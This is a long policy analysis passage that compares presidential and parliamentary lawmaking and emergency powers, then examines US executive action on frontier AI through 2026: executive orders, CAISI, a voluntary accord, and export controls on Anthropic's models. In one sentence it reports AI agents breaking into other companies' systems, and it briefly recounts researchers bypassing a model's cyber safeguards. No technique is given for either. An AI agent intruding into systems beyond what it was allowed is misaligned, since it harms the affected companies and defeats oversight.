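A president without a majority can still pass most bills. Presidents who governed alone with a minority did better than presidents who had formed a majority coalition. Cheibub and his colleagues attribute this to how coalitions form. A president whose party is close to another party on policy can make a deal on each bill and keep every ministry. A president who is far from all the other parties has to give up ministries to get any cooperation, and the partners still disagree afterwards.

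The table is least useful for the United States. In its top row, Cheibub and his colleagues combine presidents whose own party held a majority with presidents who faced a majority held by an opposing party. The second situation, divided government, occurs mostly in the United States, but the published averages do not show how presidents fared in it.

Saiegh's *Policy differences among parliamentary and presidential systems* later extended the box scores, the share of executives' bills that pass, to 52 countries and to 2012, and prime ministers still passed a larger share than presidents. Prime ministers passed about 83 per cent of their bills with or without a majority, while presidents passed 67.5 per cent with a majority and 62.6 per cent without one. Finer comparisons among presidents are less reliable, because the chapter gives the rate for single-party minority presidents as 70 per cent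 in one place and 62 per cent in another.

Part of the gap may come from prime ministers holding back bills that might fail, because losing an important vote can remove them from office. A president can send up a doomed bill to embarrass the opposition. Saiegh found that prime ministers introduced an average of 131 bills a year and presidents 109, a difference that was not statistically significant, so prime ministers do not seem to hold many back. They may still water down the bills they do introduce, which his data could not show. This matters for AI oversight because a government that passes a weak AI bill improves its passage rate, while one that loses a vote on a strict bill lowers it.

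A high box score, the share of a government's bills that pass, does not prove that the government controls its legislature. Saiegh (2009), in *Political Prowess or “Lady Luck”?*, compared governments' records in 623 country-years from 39 countries with what chance would produce. If a legislature had three members, one who always backed the president's bill and two who voted by tossing coins, the bill would fail only when both coins went against it, so it would pass three times in four. Saiegh did similar calculations for more realistic legislatures and found that governments' average record was not much different from chance. The average was 74.2 per cent, with a range from 9.8 per cent in Brazil in the mid-1950s to 100 per cent in Canada in 1955. He concludes that governments often lose because they cannot predict how legislators will vote.

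Saiegh left out the United States, where presidents cannot formally introduce bills, so researchers disagree about which bills to count as the president's. He cites a separate count of 233 American bills between 1977 and 1996, in which presidents got most of what they wanted about 69 per cent of the time. That is close to the figure for presidents elsewhere, but the two are not really comparable because the American count includes only bills that someone judged important.

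The share of bills passed also varies more among presidents than between the average president and the average prime minister. In Alcántara and García Montero's *Institutions and Politicians* (2008), which covers 12 Latin American countries, presidents passed 38.9 per cent of their bills in Ecuador between 1995 and 2002 and 95.4 per cent in Mexico between 1982 and 2003. Mexico's rate fell only slightly after 1997, when the long-ruling party lost its majority in Congress. The years differ from country to country, so the ranking is rough, but the range is so wide that knowing a system is presidential helps little in predicting a particular president's success.

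Such averages can be unreliable, as a dispute about public spending shows. The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini found, in data on 85 countries from 1960 to 1998, that presidential democracies had smaller governments. When other researchers added 31 countries, the effect largely vanished. It also vanished when Saiegh accounted for single-party minority governments, which spend less and are more common under presidents. The gap in box scores has held up better, since it remained in the larger sample.

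The one finding on durability in Saiegh's chapter is that parliamentary democracies were less likely than presidential ones to reschedule their sovereign debts. He argues that this is because a small coalition partner can threaten to bring down the government if it goes back on a commitment, while a president faces no such threat. The same mechanism could protect an AI law that a coalition partner cares about. Debt is a loose comparison, however, because governments usually default in bad economic times and many presidential systems are in Latin America, where a debt crisis hit most countries at once in the 1980s.

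### Success rate is not speed

A box score, the percentage of a government's bills that pass, does not measure how long they took. Suppose one government passes nine of its ten bills, each after two years, and another passes six of ten, each after two months. The slower government has the higher box score, 90 per cent to 60, but after a year it has passed no laws and the other has passed six. Box scores also leave out decrees and executive orders, so they cannot be used to compare a president's two routes to a policy, legislation and executive action.

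The speed of lawmaking is hard to measure because some bills never pass. If researchers average only the successful ones, a legislature that passes easy bills in weeks and lets the difficult ones die will look very quick. The usual remedy is event-history analysis, a method from medical statistics that keeps unfinished and failed bills in the sample and estimates the chance that a bill still pending at a given date will pass in the next period. For this reason, *Data Base and Sampling*, which covers bills from 18 Western European countries for the years 1981 to 1991, deliberately includes some that failed.

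Studies of lawmaking seldom compare presidents with prime ministers. Bräuninger, Debus and Wüst (2015), in *Governments, Parliaments and Legislative Activity*, analysed the success and timing of more than 12,000 bills between 1986 and 2003, but only in three parliamentary systems and one semi-presidential system. *Disentangling legislative duration in coalitional presidential systems* (2018) breaks delay down by stage for the executive's proposals in one presidential country, Brazil. Neither study can show how many more months a bill takes when a president rather than a prime minister wants it, which is the figure the AI debate needs.

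Single-country figures still show where the time goes. Italian laws passed between 1987 and 2008 spent most of the process waiting for a place on the agenda, before parliament began to discuss them. In Canada, the average government bill in the parliament before the pandemic took more than 250 days from introduction to royal assent, the longest in decades. In 2020, the Canadian parliament passed some emergency bills in a single day. It could do so because the parties had agreed to put these bills first, not because the procedure had become simpler, and members had very little time to read them.

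If bills are delayed mostly by waiting their turn, the important power is deciding which bill comes next. A prime minister with a majority usually has that power, but a US president does not, because House and Senate leaders decide what reaches the floor. This fits the theorists' view that parliamentary governments can legislate quickly, though they can also leave a bill waiting for years, and nobody else can easily bring it forward.

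### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency rules, which typically move power from the legislature and the courts to the executive and let it limit some rights. The justification is that quick action saves lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested this on natural disasters, which governments do not cause and cannot time.

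They scored each constitution on six questions, from 0 to 1. Three concern how easily the executive can get an emergency declared: who may declare it, who has to agree, and which events qualify. The other three concern the executive's powers during an emergency to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to seize property or censor the media. They then selected the years from 1990 to 2011 in which a natural disaster affected at least one in a thousand of a country's people, which gave up to 1,511 country-years from 122 countries. They related the number of deaths in each country-year to the two sets of scores, holding constant the number of people affected, population, income, form of government, region and the previous year's deaths.

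Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference overall, although more people died in earthquakes and floods where it was easy. Governments with greater emergency powers also repressed their citizens more in serious disasters, and increased spending and regulation. Bjørnskov and Voigt think that some leaders use disasters as a pretext to expand their power. After a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s, for example, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and went on to build a dictatorship that lasted three decades.

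The pretext explanation does not easily explain why the result was the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, since powers that nobody used can hardly have killed people directly. Bjørnskov and Voigt infer that the constitutional text shapes how governments behave even when they declare no emergency. Another possibility is that countries with a history of coups or weak administration tend to write sweeping emergency powers into their constitutions, and that the history or the weakness causes the deaths. The study's statistical controls catch some of this but probably not all. Constitutions change rarely, so the study mostly compares different countries, and it controls for differences between regions but not for everything peculiar to each country. Bjørnskov and Voigt also checked that disaster-prone countries do not choose systematically different emergency rules, which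 removes one objection.

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that presidential democracies were better at saving lives after disasters, even with the rich OECD countries excluded. If this is right, an executive with its own mandate may respond well to a disaster without needing the power to suspend rights or dissolve the legislature.

In April 2020 the two authors wrote on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, that declaring an emergency is associated with more deaths. Their article the following year does not support this stronger version of their finding, since it found no clear effect of the declaration itself.

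Their other work suggests that formal limits influence executives, but not always as their designers hoped. In Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), large natural disasters led to declarations more often where the legislature had more powers, so a strong legislature does not seem to stop an executive from responding to a real disaster. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, about one in seven. Autocracies broke their own constitutions more often than democracies did. In emergencies that followed domestic events, countries with two legislative chambers also did so more often than countries with one. A second chamber is often an extra veto player, and some executives may have ignored it.

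### The pandemic

COVID-19 hit nearly every government within a few months, so it is the closest thing to a common test of executives and legislatures. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than 100 countries in the first months to test the view that emergencies free the executive from other institutions. They found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had played important parts in limiting executives. Only 43 per cent of the countries with emergency provisions in their constitutions had used them, according to a summary on the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2020). Germany, for example, relied on an ordinary infection law that its parliament had already passed and then amended.

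The Comparative Constitutions Project's *New article by CCP co-director explores executive power in times of pandemic* reports an expectation that responses will fit local preferences better, discriminate less and end sooner when several institutions act together than when the executive acts alone. This is a reasonable expectation about legitimacy and proportion, but it doesn't measure how many people each arrangement saved, and a survey of the pandemic's first few months could not have done so.

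Legislatures did not always limit the executive. On 30 March 2020, Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament to let his government rule by decree without a fixed end date. Bjørnskov and Voigt list Mauritius, Thailand and Serbia among the countries that suspended their legislatures. They also cite a 2020 study by Maerz and colleagues, who found no public health benefit from violating democratic standards. A country could therefore sideline its parliament through a coup-like suspension or through the parliament's own vote, and a survey that records only whether the legislature approved would count the Hungarian vote as a check.

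The form of government predicts little about which countries acted first against Covid-19. Denmark's parliament unanimously passed an emergency law in a single day, 12 March 2020, and set it to expire a year later. The British government had a parliamentary majority and a statute that already let ministers restrict movement on their own, but it did not order people to stay at home until 23 March, probably because ministers were unsure what the evidence required. The House of Commons first debated the lockdown regulations in May, more than five weeks after they took effect.

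Inquiries have since faulted both slow and fast emergency decisions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025, based on modelling, that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000. In Denmark, the government announced in November 2020 that farmers must kill all the country's farmed mink, about 15 million, because it feared that a mutated virus in them would weaken vaccines. It had no legal authority to order this for healthy animals outside the infected areas. Ministers admitted this within days, the agriculture minister resigned, and the health authorities soon said that the variant had probably died out. Parliament passed the missing law in December, after most of the mink had been killed. In 2022, a commission of inquiry found that the prime minister's announcement had been grossly misleading about the law, but did not find that she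 knew this.

In the United States, the federal government left most of the restrictions to state governors, who acted under statutes that let them make rules alone. Weiss (2021) argues in *Binding the Bound* that this concentration of power partly explains why so many Americans resisted the rules. But partisanship also explains much of the resistance, and Americans resisted rules made by legislatures and school boards as well.

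Schwab (2026) recounts in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that all fifty governors used sweeping emergency measures, and that many legislatures then took away powers governors had held for generations. He calls this a shortsighted and constitutionally doubtful overcorrection. Supporters of the new limits would reply that months of rule by one official showed the old statutes to be too loose. On either view, the governors' broad use of their powers left their successors with fewer, a loss that no count of the first weeks would include.

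Executives can also do too little. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* notes that some leaders declared emergencies and a few used them for autocratic ends, while others did almost nothing. Constitutional lawyers have designed most safeguards to stop executives from doing too much. A legislature can forbid an act more easily than it can force a reluctant executive to use a discretionary power, and a statute that only permits an agency to act does little to help. Requiring the agency to act when certain facts are established gives courts and legislators a duty they can enforce.

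### How far the findings apply to AI

The finding on box scores, the share of a government's bills that pass, probably applies to AI in parliamentary systems. A majority government that introduces an AI bill is likely to pass it, so the time from warning to law depends mostly on when ministers decide they want a bill. American experience since 2023 is consistent with the lower success rates of presidents, but presidents have also sent Congress few concrete proposals on frontier AI. Some of the delay comes from a president who prefers light regulation, which cannot be distinguished from obstruction using box scores.

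The quick legislation of 2020 would be harder to repeat for AI. The Canadian and Danish parliaments could pass laws in a day because hospitals in Italy were already full and nearly every party agreed that the danger was real. Experts disagree about how large the danger from AI is, and Congress has not agreed on what a law should contain. Legislatures might move just as fast after an obvious AI disaster, but that could be too late.

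Disasters and epidemics also recur, so countries have had many chances to learn what works, while governments have so far made few binding decisions on frontier AI. Journalists, aid workers and nearby residents can see a flood's effects, but the main facts about an unreleased model are held by the company that built it. In the Danish mink case, the government's errors came out within weeks because lawyers could read the statute and virologists could examine the variant. A mistaken decision to block a model on secret evidence could stay hidden much longer.

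Bjørnskov and Voigt's disaster study measured powers to suspend rights, seize property, censor the media and dissolve parliament. None of these would help an official find out what a model can do. The result is a reason not to give an executive general emergency powers over AI, but it is hardly evidence about narrow ones, such as a power to demand a company's test results or to hold a release for 30 days. The study's inclusion of censorship is more relevant to AI oversight. If officials could stop companies and outside researchers from publishing what they knew about a model, they would remove the main way of discovering that a decision was wrong.

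The backlash against the governors may be the most relevant precedent for the United States, since it concerns whether executive power lasts when people disagree about the risk. If Congress thought the Commerce Department had misused the export statute, it could narrow the statute, as state legislatures narrowed their governors' powers. But Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, while Kentucky's legislators overrode their governor's veto in 2021 with the simple majority that their constitution requires.

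## US executive orders on AI: speed, implementation and reversal

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so most of what the US government has done about it since 2023 rests on decisions by two presidents and their staff. Their orders got agencies working quickly but rarely imposed requirements on AI companies, and the one order that did lasted less than fifteen months.

### Order 14110 and the computing reports

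President Biden began by seeking pledges from AI companies. In July 2023, seven companies agreed at the White House to test their models before release, and eight more joined in September. Officials already thought that pledges would not be enough, according to Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the 2023 pledge and is quoted in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026).

Biden's Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023 and gave agencies more than a hundred tasks, though few of them directly affected AI companies. The most important of these gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any publicly known model had then used. For models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe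 their training plans, how they protected the model's files from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to let Commerce demand information from companies, but gave it no power to delay or stop a model. In late January 2024, the White House announced that the demands had begun. In September, Commerce proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office. Commerce never published what the companies told it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports changed any decision.

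Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Revoking an order does not by itself cancel the rules and memoranda that agencies have already issued under it. Three days later, Trump therefore signed Order 14179, in which he told three of his advisers to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order (text reproduced in CustomsMobile's notes to the U.S. Code).

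Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order and saw its repeal as a quick correction. To those who valued the reports that the order required from developers, the federal government had given up its only compulsory source of information about the largest training runs, without anyone having to show that the information was useless.

### The institute that survived

Part of Biden's programme outlived his order. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop tests for new models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements covered only some frontier companies and did not require anyone to publish the test results.

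The institute relied on NIST's ordinary powers and the companies' consent, so revoking the order did not abolish it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In early 2026 Commerce announced more agreements with frontier companies to test models before release.

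CAISI has lasted almost two years under a president who revoked the order behind it, but it has lost influence in the process. Sanger calls it a "bit player" in the debates of 2026 and describes its British counterpart as far larger and more powerful. A new president may also find it easy to keep an office that cannot compel anyone.

### The cancelled signing of May 2026

By spring 2026 Trump's staff were writing an order on frontier models. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles led the work, which Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April hastened, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The version sent to the president for signature made review voluntary.

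On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an executive order on AI the next afternoon. Officials cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, a venture capitalist and until recently Trump's adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to an official. Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead.

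The call surprised Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried that AI-led attacks could cause havoc in the banking system. Mint reported that their team had spent months negotiating the order and consulted a range of industry executives.

A leaked draft shows roughly what the call stopped. Most of it concerned the government's own defences. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would issue binding directives to civilian agencies, the personnel office would hire more security specialists, and the Treasury would run a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A short part on AI models let developers ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", which the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, would decide with a classified test. If it did, the developer could give the government and "trusted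 partners" access up to 90 days before release. The drafters added that nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be. The telephone call worried them less than the lack of a settled process for resolving disagreements. Without the order, they argued, officials would still get access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. When a dangerous model appeared, a White House under pressure would improvise and probably overreach. They concluded that stable policy would have to come from Congress. Frazier had an interest in the matter, having proposed a similar review with Dean Ball a few weeks earlier, but he and Rozenshtein acknowledged drawbacks. Companies that took part would release models later than those that did not, and officials who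 helped choose the trusted partners could favour some firms over others.

The revised order strengthens the case for presidential flexibility. Trump signed it on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, and the main known change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks calls the cut a "game changer" because companies could fit a 30-day review into their existing pre-release checks and so take part without delay. The shorter review also eases the staffing problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed to a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. If all six had qualified, a 90-day review would have kept about six models under examination at any time, and a 30-day review about two. A shorter wait may also improve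 coverage in a voluntary scheme, since companies can stay out if they find the wait too long.

On this account, the president fixed a real defect before the rule applied to anyone, faster than a legislature could have amended a bill. But the negotiators had already spent months hearing from industry, so Sacks probably gave the president an argument his own staff had weighed, not new information. Officials could also have published the draft for two weeks of comment, which would have taken about as long as the cancellation did and let people who wanted a stricter rule answer Sacks. Some of Trump's own supporters wanted one. His former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged compulsory testing only days before.

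The call may be a sign of distortion, though Trump had also campaigned against heavy AI regulation. The decision was made badly, but the 30-day limit itself is defensible.

Frazier and Rozenshtein published before 2 June, while it still seemed the order might have been abandoned, and their fear of improvisation soon looked well founded. The June letter to Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed the order, so the order did not prevent the letter, although the review process it called for was still seven weeks from completion.

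### Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Order 14409 binds agencies, not companies. Under the text published by the White House, the director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides which models are covered. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the voluntary framework. Commerce is only consulted, although its staff at CAISI had the most experience testing models with the companies. The 30 days end when other trusted partners receive the model, not when the public does, so the public would wait longer if a company gave those partners their own period of early access.

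The promise of no licensing is narrow. Trump wrote that nothing in "this section" authorises compulsory licensing, but a standard clause near the end of the order leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. The order therefore does not stop a department from imposing something similar under another statute.

Trump set deadlines of 30 days for most of the cybersecurity tasks and 60 days for the framework, but added no money. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order also relies on the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme, to find more security specialists. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the scheme had taken on ten people since its launch the previous December.

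The framework met its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not tell reporters who had read the framework or when companies would start using it. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the morning of the official briefing for companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that firms not at the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

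Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September by 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. The groups argued that if only the largest companies know the rules, those companies gain influence over their own regulator, and smaller laboratories and those that publish their models openly are at a disadvantage. They added that Congress could not sensibly legislate without seeing how the executive was handling oversight. The framework was still unpublished a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

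Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and companies could train their models to score just below the threshold. The groups accepted that officials might withhold parts of the framework for these reasons. But the reasons do not apply to the rules of participation, such as who may join, how long the review lasts and what officials may do with the results.

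Secrecy probably helped officials write the 2026 framework faster. Commerce published its proposed regulation on computing reports in 2024, took comments, and ran out of time. The officials who wrote the 2026 framework had no public comments to answer and finished in 60 days. Secrecy also left outsiders unable to check whether the review works.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Trump responded with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed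 his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord has four layers, summarised by the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to have an outside auditor check it too, and to have independent board members oversee the results. Sanger reports that the companies also promised to give outside experts a place in their development work, with freedom to raise the alarm. That would go beyond the 2023 pledges, though the law firm's summary does not mention these experts, only an external auditor.

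Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would police each other. Under its text, the measures might become law "over time". Sacks defended it as far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. That is a fair point about speed but a less persuasive argument against domestic law. Some industry leaders had asked for federal rules, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that Trump ruled them out. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that competitors who do this without statutory backing may face antitrust claims. Plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

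Trump signed two executive orders on the same day, and neither imposed a duty on AI developers. One order told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other reorganised a government website. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the group's job as coordinating federal work and dealing with industry, consumers and religious organisations. The group has no stated power to enforce the accord. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

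The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as coordinating prosecutions and civil cases, mainly against people who misuse AI. It may also advise on new laws, provided that they promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the six signatories. The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too early to tell whether the companies were complying.

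### The record on three clocks

| Step | Warning clock | Correction clock | Durability clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing reports, Order 14110 | Companies' first duty about three months after signature | Ended after 448 days, on a new president's first day | Zero |
| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | No power to bind companies | New name and remit after about 19 months | Still at work almost two years after Biden left |
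| Draft order of May 2026 | Never took effect | Revised in 12 days | Never in force |
| Order 14409 and its framework | Signed about two months after the Mythos announcement, with no duty on companies | Framework still secret 40 days after it was finished | Untested before 2029 |
| Accord of September 2026 | No legal duty | No procedure for breaches | Untested before 2029 |

Presidents appear to act faster when the time from warning to response is measured to the signing of an order rather than to the first duty on a company. Among the measures considered here, only the computing reports imposed such a duty. That requirement did not last, while CAISI, which cannot compel anyone, has. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the same pressure may explain both outcomes, since a duty on powerful companies gives them, and a president who sides with them, a reason to end it.

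### How long orders last

Political scientists have tested the common belief that executive orders end with the presidency that issued them. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) used survival analysis on orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Its results supported the theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on features fixed at signing and partly on the later political climate. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive action that lasts* (2024) extended Thrower's data to 2021 and reported that about 75 per cent of all orders had never been revoked.

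This figure is a poor guide to whether a contested order will survive. Many orders remain in force because they have been forgotten, and many revocations only clear away obsolete orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan used a single order to revoke more than 360 old ones, nearly all obsolete, and these make up about 23 per cent of the revocations in Thrower's data.

Lowande and Poznansky found that executive orders that move government property, money or people were about 9 percentage points less likely to be revoked than orders that set a continuing policy. A new president from the other party tended to cancel the policy-setting orders. Trump's border wall, for example, was hard to reverse. Biden paused construction in 2021, but the miles already built stayed up and cancelling the contracts cost money. The ban on US aid to foreign groups that provide abortions is a continuing policy, and it has changed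 with almost every change of party since Reagan.

Biden's reporting rule was the second type, and it ended as the theory predicts. His order fits another part of the theory less well. Thrower expected orders signed under divided government to be more moderate and so to last longer. Republicans held the House when Biden signed, so his order should have been more durable. By the same reasoning, Trump's Order 14409 is more vulnerable because he signed it while his party held both chambers.

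Past revocations may also understate the current risk of reversal. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's on taking office, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On his first day in 2025, Trump revoked 78 presidential actions, though some were memoranda rather than orders. Lowande and Poznansky gave the federal office for environmental justice as an example of durable executive action because it had survived opposition from both Bush and Trump. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Clinton order on which the office's work was based.

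An order could last longer if it built up support. In the formal model of *Persistent unilateral action*, a president's order can strengthen a weak interest group and soften its opponents' resistance until a later president finds the order hard to reverse. Reports on computing from a few companies created no such group in 448 days. An order that set up a large public testing laboratory might, because the laboratory would have staff, customers and equipment by the time the next president arrived. Published test results would also last, because a later president who stopped new tests could not make the old findings secret again.

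### Whether agencies carry them out

Joshua Kennedy studied how ten agencies implemented executive orders in *“Do This! Do That!” and Nothing Will Happen*, which he summarised in a 2014 article, *Executive orders are not always effective*. He counted an order as implemented if an agency published a final regulation that cited it as authority. Between 1989 and 2011, the chance of this for any one order was just under 2.5 per cent.

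That number is less alarming than it looks because many orders, such as one creating an advisory committee, need no regulation. The chance of a regulation rose to about 8.5 per cent when an order named the agency, about 35 per cent when it asked for a regulation, and more than 67 per cent when it did both.

Kennedy also found that agencies responded less when their heads disagreed with the president or when they had a larger share of political appointees. An agency's general political leaning made no clear difference. He suggests that presidents who appoint loyalists may end up with less competent managers, but says he did not test this. If he is right, a president who filled CAISI with allies could get less testing from it.

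Kennedy's measure, which looks for final regulations, can miss other ways of implementing an order, as the two AI orders show. Biden told Commerce to require reports, but Commerce had only proposed its regulation when Trump revoked the order. Kennedy's method would count this as a failure, although the companies had been under a reporting duty for almost a year. Trump's Order 14409 asked for no regulation, so the method would count it as unimplemented even if every AI company joined the review. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) still relies on final regulations because agencies' other responses are hard to observe systematically.

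Kenneth Lowande argues in *False Front* (2024) that presidents can gain from signing orders that achieve little, because voters and journalists notice the signature and seldom check what happens next. The order on the words "super intelligence" fits this argument well, since agencies can obey it without learning anything about any model. Order 14409 fits less well, because a president who wanted only credit for it would have had little reason to hide the framework.

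### Whether a statute does better

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a 2023 paper by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University, examined 45 requirements from two executive orders that Trump signed in his first term and from the AI in Government Act of 2020, a law on the government's own use of AI. Using public information, the researchers could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements. Nearly half of the agencies examined had not published the required list of their AI uses, including some that clearly used AI. Agencies may have done some of the work without announcing it, so the true rate was probably higher.

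A statutory deadline did not guarantee speed. Congress told the White House budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI within 270 days, which meant by September 2021. The office issued it on 28 March 2024, two and a half years late, and only after Biden's Order 14110 had also required it within 150 days. The office met that second deadline to the day.

In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the order's tasks that it reviewed. The tasks all concerned management and staffing and were due by March of that year. This is much better than the Stanford figure, but the auditors could question officials and see internal documents, and they had picked tasks that agencies could complete by themselves, such as setting up a council or issuing hiring guidance. The audit did not cover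 the computing reports, so it provides little evidence of how well the order oversaw frontier AI.

Order 14179 required Trump's budget office to revise Biden's guidance on federal agencies' use of AI, but the office could not simply abolish it, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 still required guidance. The April 2025 replacement was lighter but kept a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. It also kept the public lists of AI uses, which Congress had required in a 2022 law. No AI statute required the computing reports that Biden had ordered from companies, and nothing replaced them.

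## Executive action against single AI companies in 2026

In his orders, Trump asked AI companies to cooperate. During 2026 his administration also acted against individual companies, mostly under statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. The Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, the Pentagon shut the company out of defence contracts, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to hold back a release. Officials made each decision without new legislation, and most within days.

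### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving cyber defenders early access. Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

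On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, called senior officials and said its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that it was given 90 minutes in a 1 pm call to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 pm.

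Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model, but it left Fable 5 blocked, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the administration did not explain how it would vet the partners. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

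By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. The company had also made promises, which Lutnick described in the letter lifting the controls. He wrote that it would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on later models and report malicious activity, and that only approved US organisations would have Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company can learn little from them.

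### Two accounts of the danger

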